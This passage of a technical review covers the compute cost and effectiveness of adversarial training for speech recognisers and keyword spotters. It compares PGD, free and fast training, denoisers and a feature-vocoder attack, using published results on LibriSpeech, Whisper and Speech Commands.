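Measured slowdowns are somewhat smaller. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) reported that an image classifier took 780 minutes to train ordinarily and 5,418 minutes with PGD-7, which is 6.9 times as long. *TransferBreaker* gives comparable figures for speech models fine-tuned with ten-step PGD on about 30 hours of Polish recordings, using one consumer graphics card. The time for an epoch (one pass through the data) rose from 0.42 to 2.91 hours for Whisper medium, a 769-million-weight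 version of OpenAI's open recogniser, and from 0.14 to 1.00 hours for wav2vec 2.0, a model pretrained on unlabelled speech.

Training slowed down about sevenfold for both speech models, less than the slowdown of at least elevenfold expected from the number of passes. One likely reason is that a normal backward pass computes gradients for both the input and the weights of each layer, while an attack step needs only the input gradients. The program also loads the audio and updates the weights only once per batch, however many attack steps it takes.

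### What length adds

Adversarial training multiplies the computation needed for a pass, and speech already makes each pass long. The photographs in Shafahi and colleagues' experiment had about 3,000 values each, while fifteen seconds of speech at 16,000 samples a second has 240,000. A spectrogram with a new frame every 10 milliseconds converts those samples into 1,500 frames, and an encoder that keeps one step in four reduces the frames to about 375 positions.

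A recurrent network processes frames in order, and each step depends on the result of the previous one. If it runs over all 1,500 frames, one forward and one backward pass take 3,000 sequential steps, and PGD-7 raises that to 24,000 per weight update. Extra processors cannot reduce this number. Attention and convolution process all positions in a layer at once, so they suit graphics cards much better, but the attack steps must still run one after another.

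Attention has a different problem with length, because it compares every position with every other. Doubling a recording from 15 to 30 seconds quadruples the number of pairs it compares, from about 141,000 to 562,500. This matters less for short utterances, where the feed-forward layers need more computation than the comparisons. Joshi and colleagues' recogniser uses vectors of 256 numbers and has feed-forward layers, 2,048 units wide, that process each position separately. In a network of that shape, the comparisons don't need as many multiplications as one feed-forward block until the recording reaches 2,048 positions, which is 82 seconds of audio with fourfold subsampling. Below that, the computation in a pass grows roughly in line with the length of the recording.

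Memory use grows too, because backpropagation needs every layer's output until the backward pass has used it. Joshi and colleagues' network has 12 layers that each compute attention four times in parallel, producing 48 grids of attention weights. Training must store 6.75 million of these weights for 15 seconds of speech and 27 million for 30 seconds, unless the software recomputes them when needed. The attack steps add little, because each pass can free its memory before the next one starts. In *TransferBreaker*, peak memory rose from 17.2 to 18.9 GB for Whisper medium and from 18.1 to 18.4 GB for wav2vec 2.0. But those runs used batches of only four and eight recordings on a 24 GB card, which left little memory for longer recordings.

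Engineers often leave out long recordings even in training without adversarial attacks. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) drops LibriSpeech clips longer than 20 seconds (320,000 samples) and pads the rest to equal length. *Training for Speech Recognition on Coprocessors* (2020) sets the limit at 16.7 seconds because duration strongly affects computing time, and still keeps 99% of the training data. Computing times measured on LibriSpeech are therefore for single utterances, and a lecture or meeting would need to be split into shorter clips first.

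### An estimate for LibriSpeech

There is no published figure for the compute needed to adversarially train a large recogniser on all of LibriSpeech, so the estimate here is the author's own. It starts from *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022), which attacked Whisper medium with 200 PGD steps. Attacking a typical utterance took two minutes on one A100 data-centre graphics card, or 0.6 seconds a step.

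- Seven steps take 4.2 seconds per utterance.
- The three parts of the training set listed in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for librispeech_asr* contain 28,539, 104,014 and 148,688 utterances, which makes 281,241.
- Attacking each utterance once takes 1.18 million seconds, or 328 hours. That is almost two weeks for one epoch.
- The passes that update the weights add about two days.

Joshi and colleagues trained their original recogniser for 20 epochs. Adversarially training Whisper medium for that many epochs would take about 310 days on one card, compared with 39 days for ordinary training at the same speed.

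This figure is high because it assumes that recordings are processed one at a time. *TransferBreaker* reports 2.91 hours for 30 hours of audio with ten attack steps. At that rate, LibriSpeech's 960 hours would take about 93 hours, or four days, per epoch. Its method is faster because it processes recordings in batches and does much of the arithmetic at lower precision. A small laboratory can therefore train a large recogniser against a seven-step attack, at least for a few epochs.

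Training with strong attacks takes much longer. At Olivier and Raj's speed, one epoch with 200 attack steps per utterance would take 391 days. Their targeted attack, a 2,000-step version of Carlini–Wagner, took about 25 minutes per utterance, so one epoch would take 13 years. Joshi and colleagues had a much smaller recogniser, but they still computed training examples from long attacks in advance to avoid leaving a model running for months. In *Hear No Evil*, Das and Chau (2022) called adversarial training "extremely computationally expensive" and proposed multi-task training as a compromise that requires less computation.

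The computation required also keeps tests small. Joshi and colleagues used 100 recordings, partly to save computation. Olivier and Raj used 75 for their untargeted attack and 17 for the targeted one, so a single recording changed the targeted success rate by about six percentage points. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), attacks on 999 LibriSpeech recordings took 2.8 GPU-hours, or about ten seconds per recording. Attacks on short clips can take less time. In *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model* (2020), a PGD attack on a spoken command took 1.4 seconds and a Carlini–Wagner attack took 9.2.

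### Trouble converging

Joshi and colleagues wrote that they chose fine-tuning because full adversarial training leads to convergence problems in speech recognition. They mention this in passing and show no failed run, so it is hard to tell how general the problem is or whether starting with a very small ε would solve it.

It is plausible, though, because a recogniser with random weights has to learn which sounds go with which letters, and an attack at that stage can wipe out the weak patterns it has begun to learn. Mądry and colleagues' smallest image networks failed in a similar way. *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020) also left attacks out of the early epochs, then applied them to a random share of each batch.

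### "Free" and "fast" training

Most of the work on cheaper adversarial training comes from image recognition. Shafahi and colleagues' free training does away with separate attack passes. One backward pass can produce both the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the input, because the two calculations share most of their terms, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains. The program uses the first to update the model and the second to update the perturbation. Since each pass allows only one attack step, it repeats every batch m times in a row:

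```
δ = zeros
for each batch (x, y):
    repeat m times:
        run one forward and one backward pass on L(f(x + δ), y)
        update the weights with the gradient for the weights
        δ = clip(δ + ε · sign(gradient for the input), −ε, ε)
```

The program divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total work constant. Shafahi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using a 20-step PGD attack with ten starting points per image.

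| Training | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 780 | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-7 | 5,418 | 87.3% | 45.5% |
| Free, m = 2 | 816 | 91.5% | 33.4% |
| Free, m = 8 | 785 | 86.0% | 46.3% |
| Free, m = 10 | 785 | 83.9% | 45.9% |

With eight replays, free training matched PGD-7 in a seventh of the time and lost about one point of clean accuracy.

Speech recognisers would probably gain less from free training. The image training ran for the equivalent of about 200 epochs, so eight replays still left 25 passes through the data. The same number of replays would reduce Joshi and colleagues' 20 epochs to two and a half, and *TransferBreaker*'s four epochs of fine-tuning to half an epoch, leaving half of the recordings unused. Free training also carries the perturbation δ over from one batch to the next, which is easy when all the images are the same size. Recordings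 differ in length, so the program would have to crop or pad the old perturbation, or start again from zero.

*Fast AdvProp* (2022), which uses adversarial examples to train image models, found that simply recycling gradients made training unstable. One of its fixes addressed batch normalisation, which behaves differently in training and testing. Conformers, the type of encoder that Joshi and colleagues used, usually contain batch normalisation too. Free training is still used for images, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

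Fast training, from Wong and colleagues, keeps the separate attack but limits it to one FGSM step from a random start, so each update takes two passes. With the same training recipe, it took 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD-7. Increasing the step size from ε to 1.25ε raised its robust accuracy from 44% to 46%, compared with 51% for PGD-7. Mądry and colleagues' earlier PGD-7 training had taken 83 hours, though on a different network. Much of the speedup over that came from the recipe, which varied the learning rate on a schedule and used lower-precision arithmetic.

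The drawback of fast training is catastrophic overfitting. Image researchers are still working on this problem. *SORA* (2026), for example, includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging how well other methods overcome it.

No published work appears to have tested free or fast training on a speech recogniser. The only audio trial seems to be *Adversarial Training*, an undated student project on GitHub that applied free training to a small audio classifier at an ε of 0.01. For the same training time, PGD gave more robust networks in every comparison but one. Speech researchers, including Sun and colleagues, have tried one-step training without fast training's random start.

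Attacking only part of each batch also saves passes. If the share under attack is ρ, an update takes about 1 + ρk passes, so PGD-7 on a quarter of the recordings takes 2.75 passes instead of 8. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) picks the most informative examples and reports robustness close to that of full PGD training, but only for handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. It is an open question whether the same selection would work for sentences.

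### Starting from a finished recogniser

Fine-tuning reduces the number of epochs but not the compute each one takes. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth of the original learning rate. In *TransferBreaker*, four epochs on the Polish data take about 12 hours for Whisper medium and four hours for wav2vec 2.0. Doubling the number of epochs reduced WER only slightly under an attack transferred from the public model, from 44.0% to 41.5% for Whisper medium and from 33.7% to 31.4% for wav2vec 2.0.

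The disadvantages of fine-tuning are less clear. A recogniser trained on adversarial examples from the start might learn different and more robust features, but Joshi and colleagues had no such model to compare with.

### Attacks stored in advance

A laboratory can also compute the attacks once, save the altered recordings and train on them as ordinary data. Joshi and colleagues did this to train a denoiser, a network that cleans the audio before it reaches the recogniser. They stored attacks of 10 to 200 steps, with more of the long and loud ones. A 200-step attack on each recording takes as much computation as ten steps in each of 20 epochs, and the laboratory can reuse the saved recordings in every later experiment. One altered copy of LibriSpeech's 960 hours takes up only about 110 GB as uncompressed 16-bit audio.

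Stored perturbations are fitted to the model that produced them, so they become less effective as training changes the weights, and different perturbations begin to fool the model. Joshi and colleagues' denoiser, trained only on stored attacks, failed against attackers who computed gradients through it.

*TransferBreaker* gives an idea of how much fresh attacks help. One variant trains on perturbations computed against the frozen public model, which the laboratory could in principle store. In four tests where the attacker had full access to the finished recogniser, this variant's WER was between 62% and 70%. Training on fresh perturbations brought it down to between 54% and 62%, an improvement of seven to nine points in each test. However, training against the frozen model gave better protection from attacks made on that model.

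A compromise is to store each perturbation and improve it a little in every epoch. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) does this for images. This should suit speech too, unless training also stretches or shifts the recordings at random, because the saved perturbation would then no longer line up with the sound.

### Training only a small front end

Joshi and colleagues also tried to save computation by freezing the recogniser and updating only the denoiser in front of it, using newly generated PGD attacks on the two together. They expected this to be more efficient because the denoiser is much smaller and should need fewer epochs.

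The saving is smaller than the difference in size suggests. The loss is computed from the recogniser's output, so every attack step still has to run forward and backward through both networks. Freezing the recogniser removes only its weight gradients and updates. The denoiser also works on the waveform, with one position for every eight samples, or 30,000 positions for 15 seconds of speech. At 128 numbers per position, its encoding of the sound holds 3.84 million numbers, 40 times as many as the output of one recogniser layer with 375 positions. The denoiser can therefore need a lot of memory for long recordings even though it has few weights. It also adds computation for users after training, because it has to process every recording.

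### Attacking the text instead of the sound

When the attack changes the words, training can avoid altered audio. In *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) worked on speech translation, where a single network turns speech in one language into text in another. They wanted the network to cope with the non-standard word forms that many non-native speakers use, such as "happy" where the sentence needs "happiness". Their attack tries other forms of the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a sentence and keeps those that damage the translation most. Training on these sentences as speech would require synthesising audio for all of them.

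CMRT avoids this by training in two stages. In the first, the network learns to produce close vectors for a spoken word and its written form, and to translate sentences that mix speech and text. The second stage freezes the speech encoder and fine-tunes the rest of the network on mixed sentences, in which the text vectors of the altered words replace the vectors of the original words.

This fine-tuning took 1 hour 46 minutes on one H100 graphics card. Synthesising 50,000 altered sentences took 17 hours 53 minutes, but on a much older card, so the two times are not directly comparable. The first stage of CMRT also took almost 16 hours on the H100, although a translator needs some training of this kind anyway.

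On speech with altered words, CMRT scored an average of 3.4 BLEU points higher than a plain speech translator across four language pairs. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. Fine-tuning on synthesised speech gained another 1.4 points, but it lowered scores on the original recordings by 3.6 points, compared with about 0.9 for CMRT.

CMRT does not address hidden noise. The speech encoder stays frozen during fine-tuning and never receives altered audio. An adversarial perturbation leaves the words unchanged but distorts the encoder's output in ways that may not resemble any written word.

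## How much robustness speech recognisers gained

Adversarial training protects speech recognisers well against quiet attacks that run for few steps, but much less against attacks that are louder or run for hundreds of steps. Joshi and colleagues measured this in 2022 on a Conformer, a recogniser whose encoder combines attention with convolution. They trained it on LibriSpeech, fine-tuned it on PGD-7 examples with ε between 0.0001 and 0.02, and tested it with targeted, adaptive attacks.

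Every defence in the experiment also added light random noise to the incoming audio. An attack relies on many tiny changes working together, and a little noise can disrupt them without hiding the words.

### The Conformer at three budgets

At an ε of 0.001, or about 36 dB for speech with an RMS of 0.06, PGD-7 raised the undefended recogniser's WER from 4.5% to 25.9%. Under the same attack, random noise alone cut the WER to 10.5%, and the fine-tuned recogniser scored 5.9%. Random noise, which needs no adversarial training, therefore accounted for about 15 of the 20 points gained, and fine-tuning added fewer than five. Fine-tuning was still worthwhile because it removed most of the damage that remained with noise alone.

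Random noise can also make a defence seem more robust than it is. Each attack step uses the gradient for one draw of the noise, and a change based on that gradient may not work for the next draw. When Olivier and Raj (2021) attacked noise-based defences in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, they averaged 16 gradients at every step to address this. Without such averaging, a seven-step attack uses only seven draws, while a 500-step attack uses enough draws to average out much of the noise over its steps.

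Fine-tuning helped less at an ε of 0.01, or 16 dB, where it reduced WER under PGD-7 from 63.6% to 40.4%. The way Joshi and colleagues sampled ε probably contributed. With log-uniform sampling over their range, 57% of the training perturbations have a budget above 0.001, but only 13% have one above 0.01. A recogniser trained more often on loud perturbations might do better here, but would perhaps be less accurate on ordinary speech.

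Fine-tuning barely changed WER at an ε of 0.1. This budget is five times the largest used in training, and at full strength the perturbation is louder than the speech, so this failure is only weak evidence against the method.

### One step and 500 steps

FGSM did more damage after fine-tuning than before. At an ε of 0.01, the WER under attack was 11.6% for the undefended recogniser and 20.5% for the fine-tuned one.

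A change in the shape of the loss would explain this. On the undefended recogniser, WER was more than five times as high under PGD-7 as under FGSM, so the loss must bend sharply within the budget, where FGSM assumes a constant slope. After fine-tuning, WER was only twice as high under PGD-7. PGD training tends to make the loss smoother, which brings the effect of FGSM's single step closer to that of PGD-7's seven steps.

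Loudness may also matter. FGSM moves almost every sample by the full 0.01, while PGD can leave many samples short of the limit, and few of the training examples were that loud. In Olivier and Raj's tests, even unoptimised Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 raised an undefended transformer's WER from 5.7% to 12%. The undefended Conformer's 11.6% may therefore reflect little more than the loudness of the noise.

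With 500 attack steps at the same budget, the fine-tuned recogniser's WER was 68.8%, compared with 98% for the undefended one. This 29-point gain is slightly larger than the gain under PGD-7, but a transcript with about two-thirds of its words wrong is still unusable.

Fine-tuning did much better at stopping the attacker from choosing the words. Target WER under PGD-500 rose from 40.7% to 91.1%, so an attack that had come fairly close to producing its target sentence now mostly produced other, garbled text. This matters a lot for a voice assistant that carries out commands, because a garbled command usually does nothing. It matters much less for captions or court transcripts, since the text is ruined either way.

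### How far to trust a seven-step attack

Joshi and colleagues never tried 500 attack steps at an ε of 0.001, so their best figure, 5.9%, was measured against a short attack. On the undefended recogniser at an ε of 0.01, that short attack produced only two-thirds of the WER that 500 steps produced.

Earlier results from the same group show that a seven-step attack can badly underperform. Żelasko and colleagues had run PGD-7 at the same budgets on two undefended recognisers. At an ε of 0.01, the attack raised DeepSpeech's WER to 97.5%, but raised the WER of Espresso, a transformer, to only 22.6%. Taken at face value, that result would make the undefended transformer more robust than the fine-tuned Conformer.

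Espresso was less robust than its PGD-7 result suggested. One FGSM step at the same budget raised its WER to 65.3%, so PGD-7 had missed a far more harmful perturbation within that budget. The cause seems to have been label smoothing, a common technique that trains a model to give the correct answer a probability slightly below one. When Żelasko and colleagues retrained Espresso without it, WER was 22.2% under FGSM and 58.6% under PGD-7. Both versions were about equally vulnerable to the more harmful of the two attacks, so label smoothing had mainly changed which attack worked.

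Using a targeted attack probably lowers the figures too. An attacker who only wants to ruin the transcript can directly raise the loss on the true words, which should do more damage with the same budget.

### A denoiser in front of the recogniser

Joshi and colleagues trained a denoiser only on stored attacks. Against PGD-7, it protected the recogniser about as well as adversarial fine-tuning did, but its protection collapsed against PGD-500.

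The stored perturbations were fitted to the recogniser alone, so the denoiser learned to remove only those patterns. The denoiser is also a neural network with adversarial examples of its own, so an adaptive attacker can look for sounds that it lets through or that its processing makes harmful. Finding them took more than seven steps, so this defence would have passed a test that used only PGD-7.

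The stronger version keeps the recogniser frozen and trains the denoiser on fresh attacks against the pair. If d is the denoiser with weights φ, and f is the recogniser, the objective is:

min over φ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(f(d(x + δ; φ)), y) ]

Whenever the denoiser closes one gap, the next attack looks for another.

With this front end, WER under PGD-7 at an ε of 0.01 was 25.4%, still about one error for every four words, compared with 40.4% when the recogniser itself was fine-tuned. The 25.4% was the experiment's best result at that ε.

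The reason the front end did better is less clear, because several things changed at once. The second network adds capacity, and Mądry and colleagues had found that robust image classifiers need more of it. The denoiser had also already trained on stored attacks of up to 200 steps, while the fine-tuned recogniser had trained only on seven-step ones. Freezing the recogniser also preserves what it learned from 960 hours of speech, so the denoiser only has to remove the perturbation.

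A denoiser that was not trained on attacks helps less than adversarial fine-tuning. *TransferBreaker* tested CleanUNet, a standard speech denoiser, in front of a version of Whisper medium fine-tuned on Polish. The attacker computed perturbations on the public Whisper model and did not account for the denoiser. WER was 86.7% without the denoiser, 64.2% with it, and 44.0% after adversarial fine-tuning.

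### mixPGD and its very small budget

Huq and colleagues tested mixPGD, which adds an optimal-transport term to the attack, on a smaller recogniser with convolutional and recurrent layers. The recogniser performed poorly even without an attack, partly because its simple decoder took the most likely character at each step. They trained five versions on LibriSpeech and attacked each with untargeted perturbations at an ε of 0.00004.

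| Training | No attack | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.8% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| FGSM | 33.7% | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| PGD | 33.2% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| Feature scattering | 30.0% | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| mixPGD | 29.0% | 35.3% | 35.4% |

All four defences helped a great deal, and mixPGD had the lowest WER in every test. But its lead over PGD training comes almost entirely from having a lower WER before any attack. PGD-20 raised the WER of both recognisers by about the same amount, 6.4 points with PGD training and 6.3 with mixPGD. PGD-100 appears to widen the gap by another point or so, but the PGD-trained recogniser's character error rate was 12.9% under both attacks, which suggests that the extra word errors are mostly chance. The paper therefore gives good evidence that mixPGD recognises speech better than PGD training does, but little evidence that it resists attacks better.

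The optimal-transport term seems to matter for that result. When KL divergence replaced it, WER under PGD-20 was 40.1%, no better than with plain PGD training.

Perturbations computed on a different recogniser left the PGD-trained and mixPGD recognisers within half a point of their clean scores and raised the ordinary recogniser's WER to 46.4% at most. The recogniser trained with feature scattering did worst, at 58.7%, which is 11 points higher than its WER against PGD-100 with full access to its weights. This is a warning sign because an attack with full access should do at least as well as one without. When it does worse, the likely reason is that the model's gradients are misleading and the attack has failed to find perturbations that exist.

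How small a budget of 0.00004 is depends on whether it limits the waveform or the spectrogram, which Huq and colleagues leave unclear.

If ε limits the change to a waveform on the −1 to 1 scale, the SNR is about 64 dB for speech with an RMS of 0.06. A perturbation this small is far too quiet for a listener to notice, and saving the attacked audio as a 16-bit file would round most of the changes to a single step. A defence that works only at this level would have little practical value, because an attacker could make the perturbation 25 times larger and people would still rarely notice it.

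If ε limits changes to a log-mel spectrogram that uses natural logarithms, each band's energy can change by up to 0.004%, or less than a thousandth of a decibel. If the spectrogram holds plain energies instead, a change of the same ε could be negligible in a loud band but large relative to the energy in a nearly silent one.

Comparison with other recognisers makes it less likely that Huq and colleagues' ε applies to the waveform. Żelasko and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech's waveform input at an ε of 0.0001, two and a half times as large, and its WER rose only from 10.9% to 15.2%. Huq and colleagues' undefended recogniser lost 41 points. Extra steps and an untargeted attack would explain some of that difference, but probably not all. Huq and colleagues cite *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) as a precedent for such a small budget. *Adversarial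 Attack and Defense Strategies* reports that attacks cut a speaker recogniser's accuracy from 94% to as low as 0%, and that PGD training was the best of the defences.

The results are useful for comparing training methods under equal conditions, but they cannot show how loud an attack any of these recognisers would withstand.

### Large pretrained recognisers in 2026

*TransferBreaker* offers a harder test. It mainly studies perturbations computed on public models, but it also reports results for attackers with full access to adversarially fine-tuned versions of Whisper medium and wav2vec 2.0, in Polish and Portuguese. The untargeted attack ran for 50 steps with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next, and halved its step size whenever the loss stopped rising for ten steps.

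The test fixed the SNR at 27 dB, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.0027 for speech with an RMS of 0.06. The recognisers had trained on attacks at 22 dB, which allows changes almost twice as large. At 27 dB, the noise may be faintly audible in pauses but leaves the speech fully intelligible.

In these tests, mentioned earlier, WER after adversarial fine-tuning was between 54% and 62%. Recognisers with ordinary fine-tuning had a WER between 84% and 110% under perturbations transferred from the public models, and a direct attack should do at least as much damage. Adversarial fine-tuning therefore lowered WER by at least 25 points, but more than half the words were still wrong. The paper's own, more elaborate method was within 0.6 points of plain adversarial fine-tuning in all four cases, so it offered no extra protection against an attacker with full access.

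These figures can be set beside those of Joshi and colleagues.

| SNR at full budget | Attack | Undefended WER | WER after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 dB (Joshi and colleagues) | PGD-7, targeted | 25.9% | 5.9% |
| 27 dB (*TransferBreaker*) | 50 steps, untargeted | at least 84% to 110% | 54% to 62% |
| 16 dB (Joshi and colleagues) | FGSM, targeted | 11.6% | 20.5% |
| 16 dB (Joshi and colleagues) | PGD-7, targeted | 63.6% | 40.4%, or 25.4% with a denoiser |
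| 16 dB (Joshi and colleagues) | PGD-500, targeted | 98% | 68.8% |

Louder noise does not always mean a higher WER in this table. The recognisers attacked at 27 dB did worse than the Conformer did under PGD-7 at 16 dB, where the noise was more than three times as strong. This is partly because of the recordings, which volunteers made in languages with only about 30 hours of training data. The fine-tuned recognisers already had a WER of 13% to 26% before any attack. The attack added another 35 to 44 points, and most of that increase most likely came from using a longer attack aimed directly at ruining the transcript.

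This casts doubt on the 5.9% result at 36 dB but doesn't refute it. In Huq and colleagues' experiment, raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 hardly affected the adversarially trained recognisers, so extra steps may add little when the budget is small enough. Nobody appears to have established at what point between that budget and 27 dB extra steps start to matter. The obvious experiment would have been a 500-step untargeted attack on the fine-tuned Conformer at an ε of 0.001.

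A "modest" gain therefore means something different at each loudness. At 36 dB, the fine-tuned recogniser is usable if the attacker spends little time on the attack. At 27 dB, adversarial training turns a completely wrong transcript into a mostly wrong one, which helps only if someone can tell which words to trust.

Errors in Whisper's transcripts can be hard to notice. Its decoder predicts each word partly from the words before it, so when the decoder can't interpret the audio, it can continue with fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one example from *TransferBreaker*, an attack made Whisper transcribe a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching. A CTC recogniser such as wav2vec 2.0 tends to break words into misspelt pieces instead, so a reader can at least see that something has gone wrong.

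Image classifiers have the same problem to a lesser degree. *TransferBreaker* cites 57.7% robust accuracy for the best robust classifier on ImageNet, compared with 77.0% on unaltered photographs. Whisper has a harder task because it picks from more than 50,000 word pieces at every position in the transcript.

### Attacks from outside the budget

Adversarial training prepares a model only for perturbations in its allowed set S. In 2021, Żelasko and colleagues gave this as one reason to prefer defences that process the audio before it reaches the recogniser, because an adversarially trained recogniser may remain vulnerable to kinds of attack absent from its training. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes such an attack, in which a neural network regenerates the speech with slight differences instead of adding noise to the recording.

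The attack starts with WavLM, a network pretrained on unlabelled speech, which turns the recording into a sequence of feature vectors. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to these features, and a vocoder turns the result back into sound:

x′ = V(E(x) + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.1 · ‖E(x)‖

E is WavLM and V is the vocoder. The perturbation δ may be at most a tenth as large as the features. A copy of Whisper small transcribes the new audio, and the attacker computes gradients back through the recogniser and the vocoder, then adjusts δ to make the true transcript less likely. To keep the speech natural, one penalty discourages jumps between neighbouring frames and another discourages extra energy above 6,000 Hz. The attack runs for 50 rounds.

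A vocoder doesn't have to reproduce the original samples, so most samples in its output can differ from the original by much more than any ε used in training. The output therefore usually falls outside S, even when listeners hear nothing odd.

The paper tested the attack on ordinary Whisper small and on four adversarially trained versions of it, using English recordings from LibriSpeech. It also ran several older attacks for comparison.

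| Attack | Undefended WER | WER of the four trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% to 5.9% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.1% to 9.8% |
| PGD with momentum | 77.7% | 16.2% to 17.0% |
| Momentum attack tuned for transfer | 78.8% | 30.3% to 39.1% |
| Short noise played before the speech | 99.5% | 5.9% to 6.1% |
| Feature-vocoder attack | 75.4% | 67.2% to 71.3% |

Adversarial training almost eliminated the effect of plain PGD, but it lowered the error rate under the feature-vocoder attack by only four to eight points. On Mandarin speech, the adversarially trained models had a character error rate of about 66% under the feature-vocoder attack, compared with less than 6% on clean audio. Defences that clean or filter the audio first did no better on the whole. The word error rate was 70.9% with AudioPure, which rebuilds the sound with a diffusion model, and 57.0% with WaveGuard, which transforms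 the audio before recognition.

With the attack loss switched off, the rebuilt speech had a WER of only 6.6%, so the vocoder itself does not explain the errors under attack. Ten volunteers transcribed the attacked audio with a WER of 5.5% and judged 86% of the pairs of clean and attacked recordings indistinguishable. The attack also worked over the air. When the researchers played 100 attacked sentences through a loudspeaker and recorded them again on smartphones, WER was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for clean speech played and recorded the same way.

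The contrast in the table exaggerates how well the trained versions resist ordinary noise. The researchers computed every attack on an undefended Whisper small, not on the recogniser under test. The 8% to 10% under PGD therefore measures how well perturbations made for the undefended model transfer to a retrained one. Those perturbations were loud, with an ε of 0.02 or about 10 dB, but had almost no effect. An attacker who had the weights of Joshi and colleagues' fine-tuned Conformer needed only half that ε to bring its WER to 40%.

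The feature-vocoder attack had no access to the trained versions either, which makes its success more worrying, because an attacker who had their weights could presumably do better. The attack also transferred to other undefended recognisers, with a WER of 53% for Whisper large and about 40% for two CTC recognisers built on pretrained encoders.

An attack can fall outside the training budget and still fail. The short noise before the speech is also outside the budget, because it adds new audio instead of altering the existing samples, but adversarial training made it harmless. However, the attacker had fitted that noise to the undefended model and could fit a new one to the defended model. Changes to the speech features seem to carry over better because different recognisers, including those that have learned to ignore noise, depend on similar features.

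The obvious remedy is to train on feature-vocoder examples as well, and *Beyond Waveform Robustness* suggests work in that direction. At about ten seconds per recording, attacking LibriSpeech's training utterances one at a time would take around 33 days per epoch on one GPU, or six and a half days with ten steps instead of 50. It is also unclear whether the protection would extend to a different encoder or vocoder, since the attack has been tried with only one of each.

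## Keyword spotting

Adversarial training has worked much better on keyword spotters than on speech recognisers. It raised one tiny network's accuracy under attack at an SNR of about 32 dB from below 3% to 79%, and lowered its clean accuracy by about one point. The first researchers to train keyword spotters on adversarial examples mainly wanted devices to wake up when their owners called them, rather than to resist attackers.

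### Fewer missed wake words

A voice assistant's keyword spotter listens continuously for a wake word. It can miss the word or wake the device when nobody has said it. The device wakes when the estimated probability of the keyword passes a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Researchers therefore compare miss rates at a fixed false-alarm rate.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Improving End-to-end Attention-based Small-footprint Keyword Spotting*, regarded a keyword spotter's everyday mistakes as natural adversarial examples, since a missed wake word may differ only slightly from a recording that the network gets right. They found that FGSM examples badly degraded a trained keyword spotter, and then retrained it with those examples as extra data. On recordings from a smart speaker, at one false alarm an hour, the retrained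 model missed 45.6% fewer wake words.

*Virtual Adversarial Training for DS-CNN Based Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (Wang, Sun and Xie, 2019), published later that year, replaced the extra examples with a penalty on changed predictions, much like the one in TRADES. On speech recorded from a distance, this cut misses by 31.9% compared with ordinary training and by 10.3% compared with retraining on adversarial examples. Retraining alone therefore cut misses by about 24%, roughly half the improvement in the earlier paper. The two papers used different networks and recordings, so neither percentage is a good guide to the gain on another device.

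Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Training with Adversarial Examples for Robust Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting*, continued this line of work at Meta with eight-step PGD. Clean and altered clips have different statistics, and a shared batch normalisation layer mixes them, so they gave the altered clips their own normalisation layers during training and discarded those layers afterwards. Another version had separate normalisation layers for clean clips, noisy clips, clips with parts of the spectrogram masked, and the altered copies of each. The table gives the share of keywords missed when the false-alarm rate was 1%. The decibels refer to ordinary background noise, with no attacker.

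| Training | Missed at 20 dB | Missed at 10 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Clean clips only | 9.0% | 13.6% |
| Noisy and masked clips added | 6.3% | 12.0% |
| Adversarial examples added too | 6.2% | 10.0% |
| Separate layers for adversarial examples | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Separate layers for every kind of clip | 5.0% | 7.2% |

In light noise, adding adversarial examples made almost no difference. The last row also combines two changes, adversarial examples and separate layers, and the paper doesn't test separate layers for noisy and masked clips without adversarial examples. On Google Speech Commands, a public collection of short spoken words, the same method raised accuracy from 97.3% to 97.8%, so adversarial examples can improve ordinary accuracy when that is the goal. The budgets, 0.1 to 0.4, evidently apply to the log-mel features, because perturbations that large on a waveform would be louder than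 the speech.

### Resistance to deliberate attacks

In 2023, Guimarães and colleagues used the Google Speech Commands dataset to test keyword spotters against adversarial attacks. The dataset's second version has about 100,000 one-second recordings of 35 words. A common 12-label setup keeps ten of the words as commands and adds "unknown" and "silence".

Researchers trained two networks small enough to run on a cheap device, TC-ResNet and a cut-down XVector, and fine-tuned two large pretrained ones, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. The attacker could change each sample of the waveform by up to 0.0015. If the speech has an RMS of 0.06, changing every sample by that much gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 32 dB when the word fills the clip and 29 dB when silence takes up half of it.

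| Network | Weights | Clean accuracy: ordinary → TRADES | Under AutoAttack: ordinary → TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC-ResNet | 67,700 | 95.0% → 93.7% | 2.7% → 79.3% |
| XVector | 80,400 | 96.4% → 94.7% | 3.1% → 80.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 94.4 million | 99.1% → 97.6% | 9.4% → 93.8% |
| WavLM | 94.4 million | 98.9% → 98.0% | 6.5% → 94.8% |

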